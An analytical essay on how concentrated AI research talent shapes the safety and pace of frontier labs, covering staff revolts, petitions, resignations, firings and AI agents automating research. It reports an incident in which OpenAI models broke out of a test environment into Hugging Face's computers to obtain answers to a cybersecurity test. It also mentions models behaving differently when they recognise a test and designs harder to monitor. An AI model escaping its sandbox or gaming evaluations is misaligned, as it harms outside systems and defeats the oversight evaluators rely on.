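Other findings point to shared incentives. Theory's share of computer science has shrunk proportionally more than that of systems research, although theorists need very little computing power. High costs can't have driven them out, so something must be drawing people toward AI. Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall of new ideas in structural biology, first with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules, and then more weakly with AlphaFold. Academic instrument-builders developed cryo-electron microscopy, so the cycle doesn't require a few rich companies. But the microscopes are expensive, so costs may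 have played a part.

On this evidence, shared incentives have probably narrowed published research more than the tastes of a few leaders have. The opposite could be true inside the frontier labs, because so few people choose what goes into a large training run, but outsiders can't see which ideas they reject.

A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won time on scarce machine-learning chips with those who narrowly missed out. Canada's national computing platform could allow this comparison, since Brookings reports that it could recently meet only 20% of academic demand for such chips. If cost keeps people away from alternatives, the winners should try more unusual ideas. If they mostly do more work on language models, incentives are the likelier cause. Another test would compare researchers' topics before and after they get permanent jobs, because a secure job weakens the pressure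 to work on popular topics.

LeCun's departure from Meta offers a way to test one person's influence, because Meta kept its chips and faced the same market afterwards. If its work on world models shrank while comparable labs continued theirs, LeCun's judgement had probably sustained it. Meta was also reorganising and hiring heavily around that time, so this case alone wouldn't be conclusive, but leading researchers change jobs often enough for someone to study dozens of such departures.

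## Does it make AI development safer or more dangerous?

Leading researchers have probably changed how their employers deal with elections and regulators. There is much less evidence that they have made any lab train its models more carefully. In the biggest staff revolt so far, at OpenAI in 2023, employees used their leverage to defeat a board that included several members focused on safety.

### Why a lab might listen

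A company can replace most employees who object to a project, but perhaps only a few hundred people can lead a frontier training run, so their objections are harder to ignore. If one of them refuses the work, resigns or goes public, the company loses know-how it can't quickly replace.

Researchers' preferences also affect hiring. Axios reports that top researchers choosing between labs consider whether the leaders will use their power responsibly, as well as the money, the chips and the chance of leading the field. An OpenAI investor quoted in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) said that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

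When few people can do the work, fewer people also have to agree to be cautious. Suppose a lab wants to start a training run that worries its staff, and each person who could lead it has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The run goes ahead if at least one of them is willing. The chance that they all refuse is 2.7% (0.3³) if three people could lead it, and about 6 in a million if ten could.

Colleagues talk, and one respected person can persuade the rest, so real refusals aren't independent and the true chances would be higher. A lab that has to use its fourth choice may also work more slowly. But the example shows why a single refusal rarely stops anything, and why the leverage disappears quickly as more people learn the job.

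Who objects also matters. Safety researchers may give better-informed warnings than anyone else, but a pretraining lead who refuses to work hurts the company more, because a lab can keep improving its models without safety researchers, at least for a while. Safety researchers are scarce too. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. If all 600 had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they would have been just over 2% of the roughly 26,000 people those companies employed in mid-2026.

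### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. This is the clearest example of what AI researchers can get by acting together.

It probably did not make AI development safer. Fortune (2024) reports that three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The staff may have thought the alternative was worse, since Microsoft would have absorbed most of the company with no safety-minded board. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company surviving.

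Over the following months, at least seven people who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI, according to The Decoder. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had been on the board that fired Altman, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him. OpenAI dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear what information the two had leaked.

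By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who resigned, said their number had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was appropriate to publish.

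These resignations were sincere and required sacrifice, but OpenAI kept training frontier models. The resignations may even have made later objections less likely by reducing the share of cautious researchers. If 30 of a lab's 100 senior researchers are unusually cautious and half of those 30 resign, the cautious share of its senior researchers falls from 30% to 18%.

### Donations, state laws and the Pentagon

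Researchers' influence is easier to see in politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers criticised the group in public. In late September 2026, Brockman scrapped plans to give it another $25 million.

*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with the decision. Other pressures could also explain it, and *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes it to intense backlash in general. The practical effect on the super PAC was probably modest, because the venture capital firm a16z also backed it, it had already spent tens of millions of dollars, and the midterm elections were only about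 a month away.

Employees told Axios they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with lawmakers. Curi reports that the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said what the company sees in its own technology ultimately determines its positions.

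The political explanation is at least as good. Curi's sources say executives at AI companies have adapted to a growing public backlash and now see some regulation as inevitable, so they want to shape it instead of simply fighting it. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety make clear that those laws are already in force or on the books. A company facing that trend can support a bill at the last moment and give up very little.

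One way to separate the two explanations is to compare OpenAI with companies that faced the same public backlash but had quieter researchers. If those companies changed their positions just as much, the researchers probably made little difference. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, so the employees' account, though plausible, rests mainly on their own word.

Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior officials earlier in 2026. Curi does not say what the researchers objected to or how the terms changed. Anthropic's executives were already in dispute with the government, so the researchers may only have reinforced the company's existing position. A blocked deal is also not necessarily safer, because the armed forces could buy from a company that asks for fewer limits on how they use its models.

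### A petition the bosses signed

The largest collective statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's computers to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

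The signers want the option of a slowdown later, with a neutral body able to check that every company obeys the same rules at the same time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They aren't asking anyone to slow down now.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask of how many employees had signed by that evening:

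| Employer | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are a poor measure of leverage, because the staff totals include everyone from lawyers to salespeople. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and thezvi thinks a far larger share of the famous names signed. The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes at least five OpenAI employees with pretraining jobs, among them the leads for pretraining data and pretraining systems. It also includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. It would be more useful to know what share of the people able to lead a training run signed, but nobody can calculate that without a list of those people.

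Of the 1,134 signers on akrolsmir's copy of the petition, 267 (24%) were anonymous. Some probably just wanted to avoid attention from strangers. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. If about a quarter of the signers withheld their names even then, many more might stay silent about a statement their employer opposed.

The companies supported the petition and were willing to do everything it asked of them, so it also doesn't show whether staff can overrule their bosses. Its clearest result was that rival companies said publicly that the world may need to slow AI development. In its statement, OpenAI accepted that progress might become fast enough to make this necessary.

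OpenAI did slow some of its work that summer. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company paused parts of its work on Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The breach and the test results are enough to explain both pauses, so they would probably have happened without a petition. The Astra pause was short, since the model was available by September.

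Government orders had a more direct effect. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The orders restricted public access rather than research, but officials did not need any researcher's agreement to impose them.

The signers' comments show how limited their agreement was. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. According to The Decoder, Google's Danny Sawyer thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that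 a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

So 1,200 people agreed to prepare for a decision on which they would probably disagree. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, complained that the wording played down the danger to attract signatures. But thezvi defends the trade-off, arguing that a blunter text would have lost many of the signatories whose names carried weight.

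### What one resignation can do

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic and worked on pretraining, which insiders consider one of the hardest jobs to fill. He had signed the petition in July.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, but he didn't call it fake.

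Coxon made the accusation more credible by giving up his equity in Anthropic. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Several people still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, according to Fortune (2026). The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

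Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon never said what anyone should do about the danger, which made it easy for people to agree with him but hard for Anthropic to satisfy him. If he had resigned with a specific demand, such as an outside audit before the next training run, colleagues and journalists could have checked whether Anthropic met it.

The timing also limits what Coxon can have caused. Two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The state lawmakers' letter, which urged the labs to pace development together, is dated four days before the post. Four days after the post, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. Coxon may have contributed to that promise, but the more obvious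 reason is the detailed report on the Hugging Face breach that an outside evaluator had just published.

Fortune counts this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic, warning that the "world is in peril", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Sharma was worried about bioterrorism and other crises as well as AI. None of these exits has visibly stopped a training run, though they may have had a slower influence by making governments and the public more worried.

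### Money and loyalty

Coxon's sacrifice was unusual. A researcher with $20 million in company shares loses $2 million if a public warning cuts the share price by 10%, and may also lose unvested shares by resigning. Researchers had more money at stake in 2026 because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who already has $20 million in the bank can afford to quit, and Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers have negotiated favourable schedules for receiving their shares. The researchers under the most financial pressure are probably newer ones who have been granted many shares but have not yet received any. Coxon was in that position and left anyway, but one person's choice is weak evidence of what the others would do.

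Financial interest also affects judgement in ways people don't notice. A researcher who will become rich if the company does well has a motive to believe that the company is careful, or that it would be a better leader than a rival. That belief may be true, but it is suspicious that so many researchers at competing labs hold it about their own employer.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

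OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say publicly what each researcher had done.

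The researchers tell a different story in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*):

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The letter says that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
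- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot bad behaviour. He says that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says that it failed to do so, that she opened a sensitive email by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes.

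All three also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the story damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

Both sides could be partly right. A company recovering from a security breach has good reason to control who sees sensitive documents, and OpenAI may have enforced a real rule that it had previously applied loosely. People who have just lost their jobs also have an incentive to present their conduct favourably. But Wang's account of the email, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with the reported allegation about an outside organisation, and OpenAI has published nothing that would resolve the conflict.

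The news broke the day after the New York Times reported Brockman's retreat over political donations, and Curi sees it as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, since an investigation would presumably have started earlier. But whatever the motive, if conduct that seemed normal one month can get someone fired the next, a cautious employee will avoid talking to outside experts at all.

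In August, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading this work across the company might bring it closer to the people who train models, but it also leaves fewer people whose only job is to say when something is too dangerous.

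The fired researchers closed their letter by recalling that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line employees had posted in 2023 to get Altman back. Seven hundred people threatened to leave then, and the board's decision was reversed within days. The three researchers had already been dismissed and could only ask the company to reconsider its rules.

### How a small group could make things worse

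Curi writes that some researchers now shape the debate over AI safety nearly as much as Altman or Amodei. Any agreement the companies make with the government or with one another may now need their top scientists' approval. Nobody outside the companies chose these scientists, and the public can't remove them. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, but a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

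The complaint about accountability is fair, and it applies equally to the executives and investors who would otherwise decide. A researcher who blocks a reckless project and a chief executive who approves it both choose for people who had no vote. Some researchers think neither should make that choice. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, wants democratic processes to determine the pace of AI, and says this is impossible unless the public knows much more about training, internal use of models and the risks.

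Shared blind spots are a more practical danger. Suppose five people review a plan, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. If they think exactly alike, the chance is 20%, the same as with one reviewer. Leading researchers have often worked at the same few labs, read the same papers and learned from the same colleagues, so their mistakes are probably far from independent.

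The Hugging Face breach shows that outsiders can notice a problem before the lab does. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI was slower even though it had some of the world's best-qualified people. This is only one incident, and a victim is naturally best placed to notice a break-in, but it supports the fired researchers' argument that a lab needs independent evaluators with deep access.

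Reliance on a few people also means that a few departures can spread dangerous know-how. Researchers who left OpenAI because they wanted more focus on safety often went on to build powerful AI elsewhere. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company. Anthropic was also started by people who had left OpenAI, and Coxon now accuses it of racing as well. Each move may have improved safety at the new lab, but it also gave OpenAI another strong competitor, an effect Coxon avoided by leaving the industry.

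A foreign government that wanted a lab's training recipe would have to recruit or coerce only a few of the right people. Concentration therefore makes each researcher a more valuable target, but it also makes the group easier to guard, because 200 people are easier to protect than 20,000. Which effect is larger depends on how well the labs and their governments protect these researchers, and both have reasons to keep the details secret.

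### Can rules rest on people as they do on chips?

Chips are well suited to regulation. A few companies make the best ones, a government can require those companies to report their customers, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A person's knowledge has none of these advantages. Someone can share what they know in a conversation and still have it afterwards.

A government would also have to decide whom to regulate. Insiders can't agree on how many people belong to the elite, and newcomers can join it quickly. An official list would soon miss some of the most important people, and might help a foreign intelligence service choose its first targets.

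Some governments already restrict what people with technical expertise can do. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The American rules concern chipmaking rather than language models, but they show that a government can regulate what its citizens do for a foreign employer.

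Such restrictions may slow the spread of know-how, but they can't stop it, because labs also learn from one another in ways other than hiring. They also make it harder to cooperate on safety. Any agreement between the United States and China to slow AI would require experts from both countries to trust one another and work out how to verify it. Balesni's project needed extensive contact between competing companies in a single country, and that contact was apparently part of the reason he lost his job.

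Rules about models avoid much of this. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause certain research, and other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. All of them would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme works the same way whoever trained the model. Its weak point is the tests, because developers need to know what to look for and a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

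Such a scheme still needs people who notice when a company is evading it. The most useful rules about researchers would therefore protect them rather than confine them. The fired researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A law could require the same of every frontier lab, and could stop companies from cancelling the shares of someone who reports a danger to a regulator. That would be cheaper than a travel ban and would cover newcomers automatically.

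### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

Critics of a slowdown argue that it would benefit the leading companies, which could continue selling their current models while the rules prevented competitors from catching up. On this view, support for the petition from the heads of the leading labs looks less altruistic, and thezvi acknowledges that some critics dismissed the whole effort as profit-seeking.

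The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made a related argument about open-weight models. He wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy benefits from them except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed" (Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026)). Gurley was writing about access to models, not a slowdown, and venture capitalists have their own interest in cheap models for the start-ups they fund. But if rules limiting the pace of AI development also restricted open-weight releases, the two leading companies would gain in the way he describes.

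Whether the objection holds depends on the rule. Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead. A ban on all large training runs would preserve that lead for as long as the ban lasted. A limit on the most capable models would let other labs catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the limit. The petition doesn't specify which design it means, and a government that took advice mainly from the leading labs might well pick the one that helps them.

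A slowdown could also make the researchers who lead large training runs harder to replace. People learn to lead these runs by working on them, and if the rules halved the number of runs, half as many people would get that chance each year. The current leaders would then have more leverage over their employers, which would help safety only if they used it well.

As a partial remedy, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) suggests a research commons with enough computing power, money and access to the best models for top researchers to reach the frontier without joining a private company. Konwinski accepts that it couldn't match the labs' budgets, but it could still train people who have no financial stake in any lab's success and could check a lab's claims about safety. It would also spread dangerous knowledge more widely, and people in Washington are already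 arguing about whether that makes the world safer. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the AI companies' rival plans differ mainly on whether to spread powerful AI or contain it.

### When each argument holds

Reliance on a few researchers helps safety when many of the hardest to replace want the same specific thing and their employers don't. The 2023 revolt met this condition, but the staff wanted their chief executive back. The 2026 petition had broad support, but the employers shared its goal, and its signers disagreed about what should come next. The retreat over political donations came closest. It involved an identifiable demand and a result within months, but it concerned one executive's money rather than a model.

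The researchers' leverage also has to extend to every lab near the frontier. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios describes as reaching frontier-level performance. If every leading researcher in California had refused to train a more capable model that month, Moonshot's staff could have carried on, and so could anyone who adapted its model. The refusal would have delayed progress by at most the few months that American labs were ahead, unless Chinese researchers joined in or the two governments made an agreement.

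The danger is greatest when these few researchers agree because they share an interest or a mistake, and nobody outside can check. Letting independent evaluators see what employees see would help in both cases. A worried researcher would no longer have to choose between staying silent and resigning, and a confident one would have to persuade someone who owns no shares in the company. Altman's promise of employee-like access for evaluators would provide much of this if OpenAI keeps it. The access would be more useful if the company couldn't withdraw it after a report it disliked.

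## Will AI systems take over the work of these few?

AI agents already do much of the routine work of building new models, such as writing code, running experiments and watching training runs for faults. People still choose most of the experiments and invent most of the methods. Those two jobs make leading researchers hard to replace, so the future of this small group depends on how soon agents can do them.

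### Running experiments

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. They seem to have been right about the engineering. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) that its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

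The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If those were the only two kinds of task, raising monitoring from a quarter of the total to half would lift the average from about 39% to 52%, even if the agents hadn't improved. Naveen Rao's $4 billion GPU programmer did roughly the second kind of work, so agents still usually fail at one of the most valuable jobs anyone has described.

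A 46% success rate leaves plenty for people to do. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and their outcomes are independent, an unsupervised agent will finish about 2% of projects. A researcher who notices each failure and restarts the agent can do far better. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

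Agents have replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. To measure Claude's share, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on Epoch AI's scale, from 0 for none to 5 for full autonomy.

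The index weights tasks by how long they take a human. That is sensible for measuring how much labour AI saves, but it gives almost no weight to a decision that takes an afternoon and settles the design of a $200 million training run. Claude could lead 90% of the work by this measure while the same few people still made all the important decisions.

This activity seems to make models improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by the evaluator METR, which examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On those numbers, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the historical rate.

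The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Choosing experiments

The strongest evidence that AI can replace a leading researcher's judgement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026). On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test mostly measured judgement rather than programming. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

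The best of 24 attempts is a demanding standard for the model, since the winner on each task was probably lucky as well as skilled. But the 24 experts were recruits, and the few hundred people who can lead a frontier run may be considerably better. The tasks were also much smaller than a lab's real decisions. Even so, companies have good reason to try the model. If a tenth of Opus 5.5's advantage had carried over to the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing outside its final training runs in 2024, the company could have got the same results for about $500 million less.

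Two months earlier, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reported a much less impressive result. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done hardly better than guessing.

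The two studies measured different skills. In *TasteVal*, the model can use the result of one experiment to choose the next, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. *TasteVal* is therefore the better test of whether AI can make an experimental programme more efficient, while *TASTE* is closer to a research director's decision about which programme to fund. *TASTE* also treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so a model would lose a point for preferring a good idea they had overlooked.

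### Inventing methods

AI has done worst when asked to find something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short. They already knew about the method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

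In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was designed for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

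The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' mistakes look a lot like a lack of research taste. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them when the tests failed. When AI reviewers kept telling them that the papers weren't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

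The failure doesn't look like the result of bad luck or biased graders. The papers broke basic rules, such as the conference's page limit, and a second system built on GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Still, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

Since then, OpenAI's researchers have seen AI contribute somewhat more to research ideas. In interviews for the November study, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had "helped generate" key insights about pretraining, which could mean a small suggestion or the central idea. Still, insiders consider pretraining the hardest work to staff, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would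 remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

### Why the results differ

Models do best when someone else has set the goal and they can quickly see whether they are getting closer to it. A researcher who gives an agent a three-hour task has already decided that the task is worth doing and has a good idea of what would count as success. The *TasteVal* tasks left more for the model to decide, but it could still use the results of each experiment to help decide what to try next.

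Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was bad or the test was too small. Epoch AI's task did have a measurable goal, but the models had to find a method beyond the obvious adjustments. Being able to search efficiently among known options does not guarantee thinking of such a method.

The age of the models also explains some of the gap. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed in the other studies, and the efficiency measured in *TasteVal* had been doubling about every three months. Rerunning Kirgis and colleagues' test with Opus 5.5 would show how much of the failure was due to older models. If the new papers were still poor, running experiments efficiently and having good research judgement would be less closely related than the phrase "research taste" implies.

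How much this matters for the frontier depends on what leading researchers spend their time on. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on known measures. If most of it is steady improvement, agents could take over most of a leading researcher's work even if they never write a good paper. The breakdown of algorithmic progress into a few big ideas and a lot of upkeep suggests that agents could take over the upkeep first.

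### Three possible outcomes

AI could make a few researchers matter much more or much less. The earlier example of a very unequal field of 1,000 researchers shows how far apart the possibilities are:

| Scenario | Top person's share of output | Top 24 people's share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13% | 50% |
| AI raises everyone to at least 80% of the best | 0.1% | 2% |
| Each person directs agents in proportion to their own ability | 61% | 98% |
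| AI does the research | Close to zero | Close to zero |

**AI makes average researchers nearly as good as the best.** The top researchers' share of progress would fall sharply, and thousands of people could each make a useful contribution. The number who matter would be close to the number with good agents and enough chips. Altman's guess that tens or hundreds of thousands of people could do this work would be more relevant than any headhunter's list. The empty office hours at OpenAI are some evidence for this, since researchers who once needed an expert's help can now ask an agent. *TasteVal* is too, because anyone can ask Opus 5.5 which experiment to run next.

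But this outcome may not last. A system that can give an average researcher the judgement of the best could probably soon do the work without the average researcher. People would keep their jobs mainly for other reasons, such as knowing what customers want or being legally responsible for a decision.

**AI helps the best researchers most.** The top researchers' share of output rises only if they gain proportionally more from agents than others do. If agents doubled everyone's output, shares would stay the same. There is good reason to expect the best researchers to gain more while agents are better at engineering than at judgement. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week on engineering and 20% deciding what to try, and agents then do the engineering ten times as fast. The same work takes 28% of the time, and deciding what to try now makes up 71% of it, so someone with excellent judgement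 and mediocre programming skills becomes far more valuable.

Researchers use agents very unequally. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, as incomes often do, the top tenth of researchers accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total. By October the median had risen to $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers reached $23,000. However, OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as researchers, and heavy users may be wasteful rather than exceptionally talented.

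In a survey from the same study, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. How much value this places on agents depends on which colleagues would go. If a team's output were as unequal as in the field of 1,000, the least productive 40% would contribute only 7% of it. The survey result is therefore consistent with agents replacing many people but none of the top researchers.

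Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes a similar view in his newsletter, Import AI. He sees little evidence so far that AI has the kind of insight that changes a field, but even if it never does, he expects better engineering to produce faster companies that need less labour. In such a company, a few dozen people could matter as much as several hundred do today.

**AI replaces both.** We could then infer almost nothing about who controls progress from the top researchers' share of the work. Control would belong to whoever decides how to use the chips, probably a few executives and major shareholders, along with any government able to overrule them. A company with twice as many chips could run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so whoever controlled the computing power would also control the research workforce.

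OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The *TasteVal* trend and the pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra make that goal look less far-fetched, while the failures at invention are the best reason to doubt it. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about how much faster progress would then become relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. But automating the research would give the executives control over it even if it went no faster.

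The second outcome best fits the evidence from late 2026. Agents do a large and growing share of the labour, but people still set the direction. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Outside the labs, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose directions, but for specific research questions they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine it.

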